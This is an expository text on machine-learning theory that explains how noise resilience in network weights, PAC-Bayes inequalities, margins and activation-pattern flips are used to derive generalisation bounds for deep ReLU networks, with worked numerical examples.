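# Noise resilience as a basis for generalisation bounds on deep neural networks

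## What is noise resilience, and what would a generalisation bound promise?

A trained neural network is noise-resilient if small random changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, barely change its outputs. Researchers in learning theory study this property because it may help to explain why large networks perform well on data they were not trained on. They want to use it to derive a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a network's error on new data, computed from the training data and the trained network alone. Deriving the bound takes several steps, all of which use the definitions below.

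### Errors and bounds

A classifier is a function that assigns one of K labels to each input. A training algorithm receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and returns a classifier. The training error is the share of those m examples that the classifier mislabels. The test error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the older names "empirical error" and "true risk", and call the difference between the two the generalisation gap. Nobody can compute the test error exactly, so experimenters estimate it on examples kept out of training.

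A generalisation bound usually has the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, for some small δ that the user picks. (An unlucky training set can always mislead.) If the right-hand side comes to 1 or more, the bound is vacuous: no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

A generalisation bound needs a complexity term because the algorithm chooses the classifier after seeing the training examples. If the classifier is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality keeps its error on n fresh examples close to its test error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the version for held-out data, where the two differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points. The same step is invalid on the training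 set, because a classifier that merely memorised its examples would have zero training error but could have any test error.

Nagarajan argues that we need more than the held-out bound because it is as tight as one likes but explains nothing. Using good performance on unseen data to explain that same performance is circular. On this view, an explanation should use only the information the learning algorithm had, which is the training set. A user who only wants to predict a network's error has no reason to accept that restriction. The work on noise resilience accepts it, and most of the difficulty in that work comes from the restriction.

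### Why counting parameters fails

The classical complexity term grows with the number of weights. In Nagarajan's simplified form it is √(p/m), up to a constant, for p weights and m training examples, so it becomes vacuous once p reaches m. Modern networks have far more weights than training examples. One network in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, has 1,649,402 weights and was trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For that network, √(p/m) is about 5.7.

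Better constants cannot make a loose bound useful if its complexity term depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They trained the network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same architecture and algorithm and no explicit regularisation (the usual methods for limiting overfitting). Both times it reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its accuracy on test images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The generalisation gap was therefore about 14 points in the first case and 90 in the second. Such a complexity term has the same value in both cases, so for the bound to hold whatever the labels are, the term must be at least 0.90. That is too large to be useful for the network trained on the true labels.

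Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the training procedure, can reach a large subset of the networks that the architecture allows, not just a small and simple one, since it fitted both the photographs and the noise. Parameter counts can also be misleading, because adding hidden units raises the count but can lower the test error, as Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) note in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*.

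The remaining option is to examine the particular network that training returned and how it behaves on the data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists margins, norms, compression, priors, data geometry and algorithmic bias as candidates for the missing ingredient, and noise resilience draws on several of these. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of this general approach. They note that the classical theorems concern whole classes of models, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to its test error. It is fair to ask for a theorem linking noise resilience to test error too, because a measured correlation between the two would not be enough.

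### The network and its margin

The theory mostly concerns fully connected ReLU networks. Such a network of depth D computes

f(x) = W_D φ(W_{D-1} … φ(W_1 x)),

where each W_d is a matrix of weights and φ, the ReLU function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Write f^d(x) for the output of hidden layer d, with f^0(x) = x. The pre-activations of layer d are the weighted sums g^d(x) = W_d f^{d-1}(x) that its units receive before φ acts on them. A unit is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise, and the activation pattern records which units are on for a given input. Noise can turn a unit from on to off or back again, which is a flip.

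Neyshabur and colleagues write the pattern into the formula. Let A_d be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer d that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

f(x) = W_D A_{D-1} W_{D-1} … A_1 W_1 x.

For any one input, then, the network is a product of matrices. It differs from a linear model only because the A matrices change with the input. The same notation gives the Jacobian between layers, the matrix of derivatives of layer d's pre-activations with respect to those of an earlier layer d′. It equals W_d A_{d-1} W_{d-1} … W_{d′+1} A_{d′}, the product of the weight matrices between the two layers with the inactive units zeroed out. It describes how a small disturbance to the pre-activations at layer d′ changes those at layer d. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, bounds how much the disturbance can grow.

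The network outputs K scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the network is right. The margin loss at a threshold γ > 0 is the share of examples with a margin below γ. It counts every error and also every correct prediction with a margin below γ, so it is at least as large as the error. Many bounds replace the training error with the margin loss on the training set.

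A small network shows all of these at once. Let the input be (0.6, 0.8) and let two hidden units have the weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.4). The pre-activations are 1.0 and −0.02, so the pattern is on, off. If the output layer has the rows (1, 2) and (0.4, 1), the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, and the margin is 0.6 if the first class is correct. The Jacobian from the hidden layer to the scores has the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 0) because the second unit is off and contributes nothing. But its pre-activation is only 0.02 below zero, so a small increase would turn it on, and its output weights, 2 and 1, would then affect the scores.

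Margins mean little without a scale, because doubling every weight in the last layer doubles all the margins and changes no prediction. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore compare margins with the size of the weights. Margins can also be compared with how much the scores change when noise is added to the weights.

### Noise in the weights

Nagarajan makes this precise by considering how much some quantity that the network computes on a fixed labelled input, such as the margin, changes when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every weight. The network is (σ, ν)-noise-resilient at that input, for a tolerance Δ, if the quantity changes by more than Δ/2 with probability at most ν. The same network can therefore be resilient at one input but not at another.

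The effect of noise is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two classes. It has one weight vector w, and the sign of the score w·x decides the class. The margin is the score times the correct label, +1 or −1. Suppose the input x has norm 1, the margin is 0.5, and we add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each weight. If u is the vector of noise, the score changes by u·x, which is Gaussian with variance σ²‖x‖² = 0.01. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so the margin equals five standard deviations, and the noise reverses the classification about once in 3.5 million draws.

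The number of weights does not affect this. With 10,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 10, twenty times the margin, but nearly all of that length is at right angles to x and has no effect on the score. An adversary who could choose the direction would need a change only slightly longer than 0.5. Random noise is a much milder test than worst-case noise, and the hope of better bounds depends largely on that difference.

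Nagarajan's definition limits how far noise may move the score, even when the answer stays correct. With Δ = 0.5 the limit is 0.25, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the score moves further in 1.2% of draws. His theorem sets ν, the allowed fraction of such draws, at 1/√m, which is 0.45% for 50,000 training examples. This classifier therefore narrowly fails at σ = 0.1 and would pass at σ = 0.087.

Noise can also enter a network elsewhere, and resilience to one kind need not bring resilience to another. In the linear classifier, noise on the input changes the score with standard deviation σ‖w‖, whereas noise on the weights changes it with standard deviation σ‖x‖. If w has norm 20, input noise of 0.1 per coordinate shifts the score by about 2, well over the margin of 0.5, while the effect of weight noise is still 0.1. In a deep network, one can also add noise to the output of a hidden layer, so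 that only the later layers act on it. This is closely related to weight noise, because noise in W_d reaches the pre-activations of layer d as Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ‖f^{d-1}(x)‖, as Nagarajan's derivation shows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, mention evidence that deep networks resist input noise too, but their proof uses only weight noise.

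Algorithmic stability differs from noise resilience, although some papers call the latter "noise stability". An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes what it returns. Testing this requires changing the data and training again, whereas noise resilience is a property of a single trained network. The standard version, uniform stability, ignores the labels, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it cannot distinguish a network that learned from correctly labelled photographs from one that memorised random labels. Noise resilience could in principle distinguish them, because the two networks have different weights.

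### Where the idea came from

The link between noise and generalisation began as an argument about description length. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed that a network generalises well if its weights hold much less information than the outputs it must learn, and controlled that information by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. A year later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* presented an algorithm that searches for flat minima, which are large connected regions of weight space where the training error stays about equally low. Many of the weights in such a region can be specified with low precision, and so in fewer bits, and the principle of minimum description length favours shorter descriptions. On a toy problem with 200 noisy training points, the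 algorithm came within 0.25 percentage points of the best possible error in each of ten runs, while ordinary training missed by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The idea returned to prominence when Keskar and colleagues compared batch sizes, the number of examples that gradient descent uses per step. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, Keskar's group found that large batches led to networks that generalised worse, and suggested sharpness, the sensitivity of the training error to changes in the weights, as a measure of complexity.

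### Training inputs and unseen inputs

Flatness and sharpness are properties of the training loss, so anyone with the network and the training set can measure them by adding noise, running the training inputs again and comparing the outputs. These measurements are not enough to bound the test error. The standard approach uses the PAC-Bayes inequality, which limits the average error of noisy copies of a network. Extending that bound to the original trained network requires knowing that noise barely changes the outputs on unseen inputs too.

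For the linear classifier this is easy. The effect of the noise is σ‖x‖ at every input, so it is the same 0.1 for an unseen input of norm 1 as for a training input, and only the unseen input's margin is unknown. In a ReLU network the effect also depends on the pre-activations, the activation pattern and the Jacobians at that input. Training may have made all of these favourable only at the 50,000 training inputs. Assuming that they are equally favourable at test inputs, which Nagarajan and Kolter call "cheating", means assuming that good behaviour carries over from seen to unseen data, which is a large part of what the bound was supposed to prove.

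Measuring resilience on held-out inputs would break the rule about information, and anyone who has labelled held-out examples can simply count the errors on them. The spectral norms of the weight matrices alone can be used to limit the effect of noise for all inputs at once. This obeys the rule, but the limit is loose because the norms multiply from layer to layer. Nagarajan and Kolter put the norms at 2 or 3 in practice, and ten layers at 2 already give a factor of about 1,000. They instead check the conditions for resilience on the training inputs and then prove that those conditions also hold on most unseen inputs.

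## How does adding noise to the weights give a bound, and on which network?

The PAC-Bayes inequality gives a bound for noisy copies of the trained network, and extending it to the trained network itself requires a further argument.

### The PAC-Bayes inequality

The inequality involves two probability distributions over networks of the same architecture. The user fixes one of them, P, before seeing the training data. The other, Q, may depend on the data in any way. Take any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every Q satisfies

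average test loss ≤ average training loss + 2√((2KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)),

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The usual name for P is the prior and for Q the posterior, although, as Neyshabur and colleagues point out, Q need not be the posterior that Bayes' rule would give.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. It is the average of ln(q/p) over networks drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on networks that are unlikely under P.

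The proof starts from a single network fixed in advance. A large gap between its training and test loss is exponentially rare, so exp(2m × gap²) has a modest average over training sets. This remains true after averaging over P, because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is therefore below roughly m/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. The last step moves from P to Q, and the KL term accounts for choosing Q after seeing the data. For any function g of the network, the average of g under Q is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. Setting g = 2m × gap² limits the average squared gap under Q to about (KL + ln(m/δ))/2m, and taking the square root gives the bound. The constants in the displayed form are looser than this argument needs.

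### Gaussian noise around the trained weights

Let w be the vector of trained weights and z the vector of random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. For Q, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of w. For P, add the same kind of noise to z. A network drawn from Q has weights v = w + u, where u is the noise, and

ln(q(v)/p(v)) = (‖v − z‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²) = (‖w − z‖² + 2u·(w − z))/(2σ²).

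The noise has mean zero, so the term with u vanishes on average, which leaves

KL = ‖w − z‖²/(2σ²).

The number of weights does not appear. It matters only if a larger network ends up further from its starting point.

Suppose m = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and training has moved the weights a distance of 5. With σ = 0.1, the KL is 1,250 and the inequality adds about 0.41 to the average training error. With σ = 0.01, the KL is 125,000 and the added term is about 4.1, so the bound is vacuous.

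The bound depends heavily on where the prior is centred. Centring it on the origin replaces ‖w − z‖ with ‖w‖, which is already large for the random initial weights of a large network. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, centred their prior on the initial weights instead. One of their networks has 471,000 weights, and its initial weight vector has length about 24. With σ = 0.1, a prior centred on the origin would give a KL of about 29,000 before any training, which by itself makes the added term about 2 for 60,000 examples.

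### Expected sharpness and the choice of σ

Neyshabur and colleagues rewrite the inequality so that the trained network's own training error appears in it:

average test error ≤ training error of w + expected sharpness + 2√((‖w − z‖²/σ² + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)).

Expected sharpness is the average training error of the noisy copies minus the training error of w. It is the only term that depends on how the network responds to noise.

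A larger σ lowers the last term and usually raises the expected sharpness. The last term is roughly proportional to 1/σ once KL dominates the logarithm. Expected sharpness grows like σ² when the loss is smooth, the weights are near a minimum and σ is small. In the example above, the last term drops below 1 only when σ exceeds about 0.04, and it is still 0.21 at σ = 0.2. The bound is useful only if the network's training error stays low under noise of that size.

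Strictly, the user cannot tune σ on the training data, because σ is part of the prior. The standard remedy is to fix a list of candidate values in advance and divide δ among them, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously. Dziugaite and Roy used an infinite list of prior variances, 0.1 × e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, and assigned the jth value a fraction 6/(π²j²) of δ. Even for the thousandth value, dividing δ this way adds only about 14 to a KL that is usually in the thousands.

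### The first bounds computed this way

In 2001 Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, applied the inequality to small networks with two hidden units. They trained a network and then searched, for each weight separately, for the noise level that lowered training accuracy by a set amount, 5 percentage points on one problem and 1 on the other. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy too much, so they shrank all the noise by a common factor until the drop matched the target. The result is a stochastic network, which draws new weights at every evaluation. The bound applies to the error of this stochastic network and not to that of the trained one, hence the "(Not)" in the title.

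The experiments used 100 training examples for a synthetic problem and 200 for a standard one called ADULT. The bounds were below 1, and two to three orders of magnitude below the best available bound for a deterministic network. The noise also raised the error less on test data than on training data. On ADULT, the stochastic network's test error was typically about half a percentage point above the trained network's, compared with the full point allowed in training.

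This method fails for large networks because a single weight often has a negligible effect on training error, so measuring its sensitivity alone provides little information. Dziugaite and Roy instead started from a trained network and used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself, adjusting the centre of Q, a separate noise level for each weight and the variance of the prior. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 training examples from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They also trained one network on random labels.

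| Network (hidden layers) | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, stochastic network | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

The first two rows have the smallest and largest bounds among the six networks trained on true labels. The bounds are about five or six times the stochastic networks' actual test error, but they are far below 0.5, the error of guessing, even though the networks have many more weights than training examples. A fivefold increase in the number of weights raised the bound by only 0.06. For random labels the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

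Part of the success comes from a tighter version of the inequality. It limits the KL divergence between two coins, one whose bias is the average training error and one whose bias is the average test error, to (KL + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1). When the training error is near zero, the gap then scales like KL/m rather than its square root. With the same KL of 5,144, the square-root form above would have given a bound of about 0.89 instead of 0.161. The choice of inequality can therefore matter as much as the network's resilience. The proofs for deterministic networks described below use the square-root form.

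### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, under most definitions of flatness, sharp minima of ReLU networks can generalise as well as flat ones. The ReLU function satisfies φ(αa) = αφ(a) for every positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the network's function and test error unchanged, but can greatly change its sensitivity to noise in the weights.

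In the small network of the previous section, with hidden weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.4), output rows (1, 2) and (0.4, 1), and input (0.6, 0.8), the score of the first class is 1.0, and noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes it by 0.1 or 0.2. Dividing the hidden weights by 100 and multiplying the output weights by 100 leaves the score at 1.0, but the same noise on the hidden weights now often changes it by 10 or more, because the output layer magnifies that noise 100 times as much as before. By choosing the scaling factor α, Dinh and colleagues could make the curvature of the training loss at any minimum with nonzero curvature as large as they liked. They also proved that the region of low loss around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so this volume is not a useful measure of flatness either.

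This refutes the claim that sharpness on its own determines test error, but it does not contradict the PAC-Bayes inequality, which holds for both versions of the small network and is only looser for the rescaled one. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness matters only in combination with KL, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs support this. Among their smaller networks, those trained on random labels were less sharp under worst-case noise than those trained on true labels, so ranking them by sharpness alone gave the wrong order. When they compared networks at the same expected sharpness, 0.05, those trained on random labels had a larger norm and therefore a larger KL.

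Dinh and colleagues remark that KL, unlike flatness, does not change when the parameters are transformed. If the prior, the trained weights and the noise all undergo the same rescaling, KL, the average errors and therefore the bound stay the same. But the prior has to be fixed before the data arrive, so nobody can pick the most favourable scale afterwards. A proof has to set the scale by a rule that is valid in advance, or cover a list of candidate scales, which loosens the bound.

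Later work further weakens the case for flatness. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks and proves that flatness implies good generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, though training methods that seek flat minima sometimes still find networks that generalise well. The outcome depends on the data distribution and the architecture.

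### Why the bound covers only the noisy copies

The left-hand side of the inequality is an average over Q. Any single network has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution, so the error of w does not affect this average. Shrinking σ to zero would make all the copies equal to w, but KL would then go to infinity. If the average test error of the copies is at most 0.16, Markov's inequality guarantees that at least half of them have a test error of at most 0.32, but it does not guarantee that w is in that half.

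On test data, the trained network w usually does better than its noisy copies, as it did in every one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks with true labels. It would be quite unlucky to find a trained network that does badly when the networks around it do well, but these test results don't prove that it can't happen.

Sometimes the noisy network is the one that will be used. Analog chips store weights as the electrical conductances of memory devices, whose random errors perturb every weight. For such hardware, *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average test loss under noise, so the bound doesn't need to be transferred to a noiseless network. The paper scales the noise to the largest weight in each filter, which also prevents a network from gaining resilience just by having bigger weights.

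Their theorem suggests training with more noise than the chip will have. If σ is small and the test loss curves upwards on average around w, more noise raises the average test loss. A PAC-Bayes bound on the average test loss at a larger σ therefore also holds at the smaller one, and the larger σ makes the complexity term smaller. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With test noise of 0.07, accuracy was 59.4% after training with matching noise, 61.4% after training with noise of 0.08, and 47.1% without training noise. At a test noise of 0.02, the extra training noise made no real difference.

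The experiment is stronger evidence for the advice than the theorem is. Reducing an upper bound on the error does not necessarily reduce the error, and this bound is very loose. The network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the complexity term falls below 1 only if the noise is about seven times as large as a typical weight.

### Requiring noise to be harmless on every input

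Some later bounds replace the noisy network with a compressed copy. The oldest way back to the trained network itself comes from proofs about linear classifiers, which Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, adapted to deep networks. They require that, with probability at least 1/2, a draw of the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input at once. If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

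test error of w ≤ margin loss of w on the training set at γ + 4√((KL + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)).

The proof discards the harmful draws and applies PAC-Bayes to the distribution of those that remain. At least half of the draws remain, so KL rises to at most 2(KL + 1). In every remaining copy, each score differs from that of w by less than γ/4, so the difference between two scores changes by less than γ/2. If w mislabels an unseen input, each copy therefore has a margin below γ/2 on that input. The test error of w is then at most the copies' test margin loss at γ/2, which PAC-Bayes bounds by their training margin loss at γ/2 plus the complexity term. On the training set, w has a margin below γ wherever a copy has a margin below γ/2, so the copies' training margin loss at γ/2 is at most that of w at γ.

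The first comparison concerns unseen inputs, so checking the noise on the training set is not enough. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore cover all inputs of norm up to B, whether or not the data distribution produces them.

This requirement forces the noise to be much smaller, even for the linear classifier of the previous section. For one input of norm 1, noise of σ = 0.087 kept the change in score within 0.25 in all but 0.45% of draws. But for any given noise vector u, the worst input of norm 1 points in the same direction as u, and its score changes by the full length of u. With 10,000 weights that length is about 100σ, so σ has to fall to about 0.0025 to keep the change within 0.25. KL is proportional to 1/σ², so it rises by a factor of about 1,200. Nagarajan and Kolter's later proof uses a milder requirement, which lets each input have its own small set of harmful draws.

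For a deep network the proof also has to limit how far noise spreads through the layers. Let U_i be the noise in the weight matrix W_i, and suppose that its spectral norm is at most 1/D of that of W_i, where D is the depth. At each layer the change in the output has two sources. The layer multiplies the change inherited from below by at most ‖W_i‖ + ‖U_i‖, and its own noise adds at most ‖U_i‖ times the size of the incoming signal. That signal is in turn at most B times the product of the norms below. The ReLU function never enlarges a difference, so adding up over the layers gives a total change of at most

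e B (‖W_1‖ × … × ‖W_D‖) × (‖U_1‖/‖W_1‖ + … + ‖U_D‖/‖W_D‖).

The product of the spectral norms then limits σ. For D layers of width h that all have spectral norm β, with inputs of norm at most B and a margin of γ, the proof uses σ = γ/(42DBβ^(D−1)√(h ln(4hD))). Ten layers of width 1,000 with spectral norms of 2, inputs of norm 1 and a margin of 10 give σ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the trained weights were only a distance of 5 from the centre of the prior, the KL divergence would be about 6 × 10¹³.

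Before adding any noise, Neyshabur and colleagues rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm. This leaves the function unchanged, and every rescaled version of a network gets the same bound. If the spectral norms are all close to 1, their product does not grow with depth. But even in the best case, where the product, the input norm and the margin cancel out, the bound improves on counting parameters only for weight matrices with special structure, such as low rank or many similar units, and not for random-looking ones. Neyshabur and colleagues add that a bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which uses a different kind of proof, is always at least as good as theirs.

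### Staying close to a fixed starting point

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same argument to justify fine-tuning a network only slightly. The network starts with weights that carry out a known algorithm, a fixed cascade of filters that computes statistics of image textures. Training then keeps the network close to those weights so that a reader can still interpret it.

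For the bound, they assume stability throughout a ball of radius R around the initial weights. At every point of the ball, a change of spectral norm at most τ in each layer must alter the scores by less than γ/4 on every permitted input. They centre the prior on the initial weights and choose σ so that at least half of the noise draws stay within τ. The earlier argument then bounds the test error of the trained, deterministic network by its margin loss on the training set plus

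4√((R²h ln(4Dh)/τ² + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)).

For fixed τ and γ, the gap is proportional to R/√m, apart from the logarithmic term. Zhang and colleagues present this as a principle for designing training rather than a way to certify a particular network, since held-out data can do that. On four image datasets, networks whose weights moved less during fine-tuning tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

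The stability assumption is stronger than it looks because it also applies to the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. With ten layers of width 1,000 and 60,000 examples, the added term is below 1 only if R is less than about 0.6τ. Each layer has then moved by less than τ, so by assumption the trained network's scores differ from the initial network's by less than γ/4 on every input. The initial network must therefore already classify correctly every training example on which the trained network has a margin of at least γ. At these sizes, a useful bound requires the initial network to be nearly as good as the trained one, although the theorem itself applies even if the initial network performs poorly, as Zhang and colleagues write.

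## What happens to noise inside a ReLU network, and why do activation patterns matter?

The product of the layers' spectral norms gives a worst-case bound on the effect of noise across all inputs. For a particular input, the effect is usually far smaller, and it is easy to calculate as long as no unit switches between active and inactive.

### Noise under a frozen pattern

If the activation pattern for an input x is frozen, so that every unit stays on or off as it was before the noise, the network's output is the product W_D A_{D-1} W_{D-1} … A_1 W_1 x, where the A matrices are constant. This product is linear in each weight matrix when the others are fixed, so doubling the noise in one matrix doubles the resulting change in the output.

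Nagarajan and Kolter add the noise one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Suppose that the layers below d′ already have their noise, and that layer d′ now receives the noise matrix U. The pre-activation of unit h in layer d then changes by

(row h of J) · U · f^{d′−1},

where J is the Jacobian from layer d′ to layer d, and f^{d′−1} is the output of the layer just below the noise. The product U f^{d′−1} is what the noise adds to the pre-activations of layer d′. Each of its entries is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, with standard deviation σ‖f^{d′−1}‖. The row of J combines these entries into one number, which multiplies the standard deviation by the length of the row. The change is therefore Gaussian with mean 0 and

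standard deviation = σ × ‖row h of J‖ × ‖f^{d′−1}‖.

The layers above d′ have no noise yet, so J is the Jacobian of the trained network and can be computed. The vector f^{d′−1} includes noise from the layers below, so a proof has to allow for a slight increase in its norm. Summing over all layers d′ up to d gives the total change at unit h. The input has to be fixed before the noise is drawn, because an input chosen afterwards could align with U.

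The small network from the first section has input (0.6, 0.8), pre-activations 1.0 and −0.02, and output rows (1, 2) and (0.4, 1). The second unit is off, so its large output weights have no effect and the Jacobian row for the first score is (1, 0). Because the input has norm 1, noise in the hidden weights with σ = 0.01 changes that score with standard deviation 0.01. The hidden layer's output is (1, 0), also of norm 1, so noise in the output weights contributes another 0.01. The two contributions are uncorrelated, which makes the total standard deviation about 0.014.

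### Why the spectral norms do not multiply

A matrix stretches a vector by its full spectral norm only in its worst direction. For the norms of several layers to multiply, each layer has to turn its input towards the worst direction of the next. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product of their norms is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. The Jacobian between layers is the product of the matrices themselves, so its norm here is 1.

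Random matrices behave similarly. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that its rows have length about 1, has a spectral norm near 2, but it roughly preserves the length of a vector fixed in advance. Ten such layers barely stretch a typical input, even though the product of their spectral norms is about 1,000. ReLU shrinks the signal by zeroing about half of the units. Nagarajan and Kolter expect trained networks to keep weight norms of this order, since gradient descent does not move the weights far from their random start.

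Their measurements on a network of depth 11 and width 1,280, trained on 4,096 MNIST digits, agree with this. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms, each about 2, by an input norm of about 10 gives an upper bound of around 10,000 on the norm of the tenth layer's output. The observed norms were at least 100 times smaller. The rows of the Jacobians into that layer were also far shorter than the product of norms would allow.

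The frozen-pattern formula permits much more noise than Neyshabur and colleagues' worst-case formula from the previous section. For ten layers of width 1,000 with spectral norms of 2, an input of norm 1 and σ = 0.001, the worst-case formula allows the scores to change by more than 800. If the Jacobian rows and the layer outputs at that input all have norm 1, the frozen-pattern formula gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.003. Some of the difference arises because the worst-case formula uses the spectral norm of each noise matrix, which is about 2σ√1,000, or 0.06, while each unit receives noise of only 0.001.

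*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) makes a similar substitution in the worst-case argument, replacing the product formula with a first-order expansion that uses the derivatives of the outputs with respect to each layer's weights. The spectral norm of this derivative matrix is at most the product of the other layers' norms times the input norm, so the expansion can only improve on the product. In a network with K output scores, at most K independent combinations of a layer's weights affect the output to first order, and the paper uses this to replace a factor of h², for layers of width h, with K. But the expansion is an approximation, and in a ReLU network it can fail when the noise switches units on or off.

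### When noise flips a unit

A unit flips if the noise pushes its pre-activation across zero. If only the unit's own incoming weights are noisy, its pre-activation shifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖f‖, where f is the output of the layer below. With σ = 0.01 and ‖f‖ = 1, a unit with pre-activation 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero and flips with probability about 0.16. A unit with pre-activation 0.1 is ten standard deviations from zero and flips with probability below 10⁻²².

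In the small network, the second unit's pre-activation is −0.02. At σ = 0.01 this is two standard deviations below zero, so the unit turns on in 2.3% of draws. When it does, its pre-activation is only just above zero, and it adds about 0.0075 to the first score on average. At σ = 0.1 the unit turns on in 42% of draws and then adds about 0.15, as much as the typical change under the frozen pattern.

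A flip therefore causes no jump in the output, but it does make the frozen-pattern formula wrong. For any two numbers a and b, φ(a) − φ(b) = s(a − b) for some s between 0 and 1. If a and b are both positive, s is 1, and if both are negative, s is 0. If the signs differ, s lies in between. An exact formula for the change in the output thus looks like the frozen one, except that the A matrices have fractions in place of 0 or 1 for the units that flipped. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) uses an identity of this kind to compare two networks whose weights are both near the same random initialisation. It finds that the outputs and activation patterns of two such networks differ little if the networks are sufficiently wide.

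Because the fractions depend on the noise, the factors in (row of J) · U · f are no longer independent. The change therefore need not be Gaussian, and its size need not follow from the Jacobians of the original network. Flips in one layer also alter the input to the next, which can cause more flips there.

The simplest remedy is to choose σ so small that no unit is likely to flip. Let s = σ‖f‖ be the standard deviation at one unit. The Gaussian tail bound limits the probability of a change larger than t to 2exp(−t²/2s²). A network of depth D and width H has fewer than DH hidden units. If each unit exceeds t with probability at most δ/(DH), then the probability that any of them does is at most δ. Setting 2exp(−t²/2s²) = δ/(DH) and solving for t gives

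t = σ‖f‖√(2 ln(2DH/δ)).

If every pre-activation exceeds this threshold in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the noise in the units' own incoming weights flips none of them. For D = 8, H = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 5.3σ‖f‖. It hardly depends on the width, rising only to 6.5σ‖f‖ with a million units per layer.

Noise from lower layers raises the threshold. Nagarajan and Kolter add up the contributions of all the layers below, each multiplied by the length of its Jacobian row. If all the row lengths and layer norms are 1, a unit in the seventh hidden layer needs a pre-activation of about 7 × 5.3σ, or 0.37 at σ = 0.01. The argument moves up the network layer by layer. If no unit below has flipped, the noise arriving at the next layer follows the frozen-pattern formula, and meeting the threshold there rules out flips with high probability.

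Real pre-activations are often too small to avoid flips. If the 1,000 pre-activations of a layer form a vector of norm 1, their typical size is about 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.053 for σ = 0.01. If they also follow a Gaussian distribution, about 10% of the units flip at σ = 0.01 and about 1% at σ = 0.001. The smallest of the 1,000 typically has a magnitude of about 0.00003, so σ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to avoid every flip in this layer on this one input. Nagarajan and Kolter nevertheless rule out all flips, so their bound includes a term for the smallest pre-activation on the training inputs.

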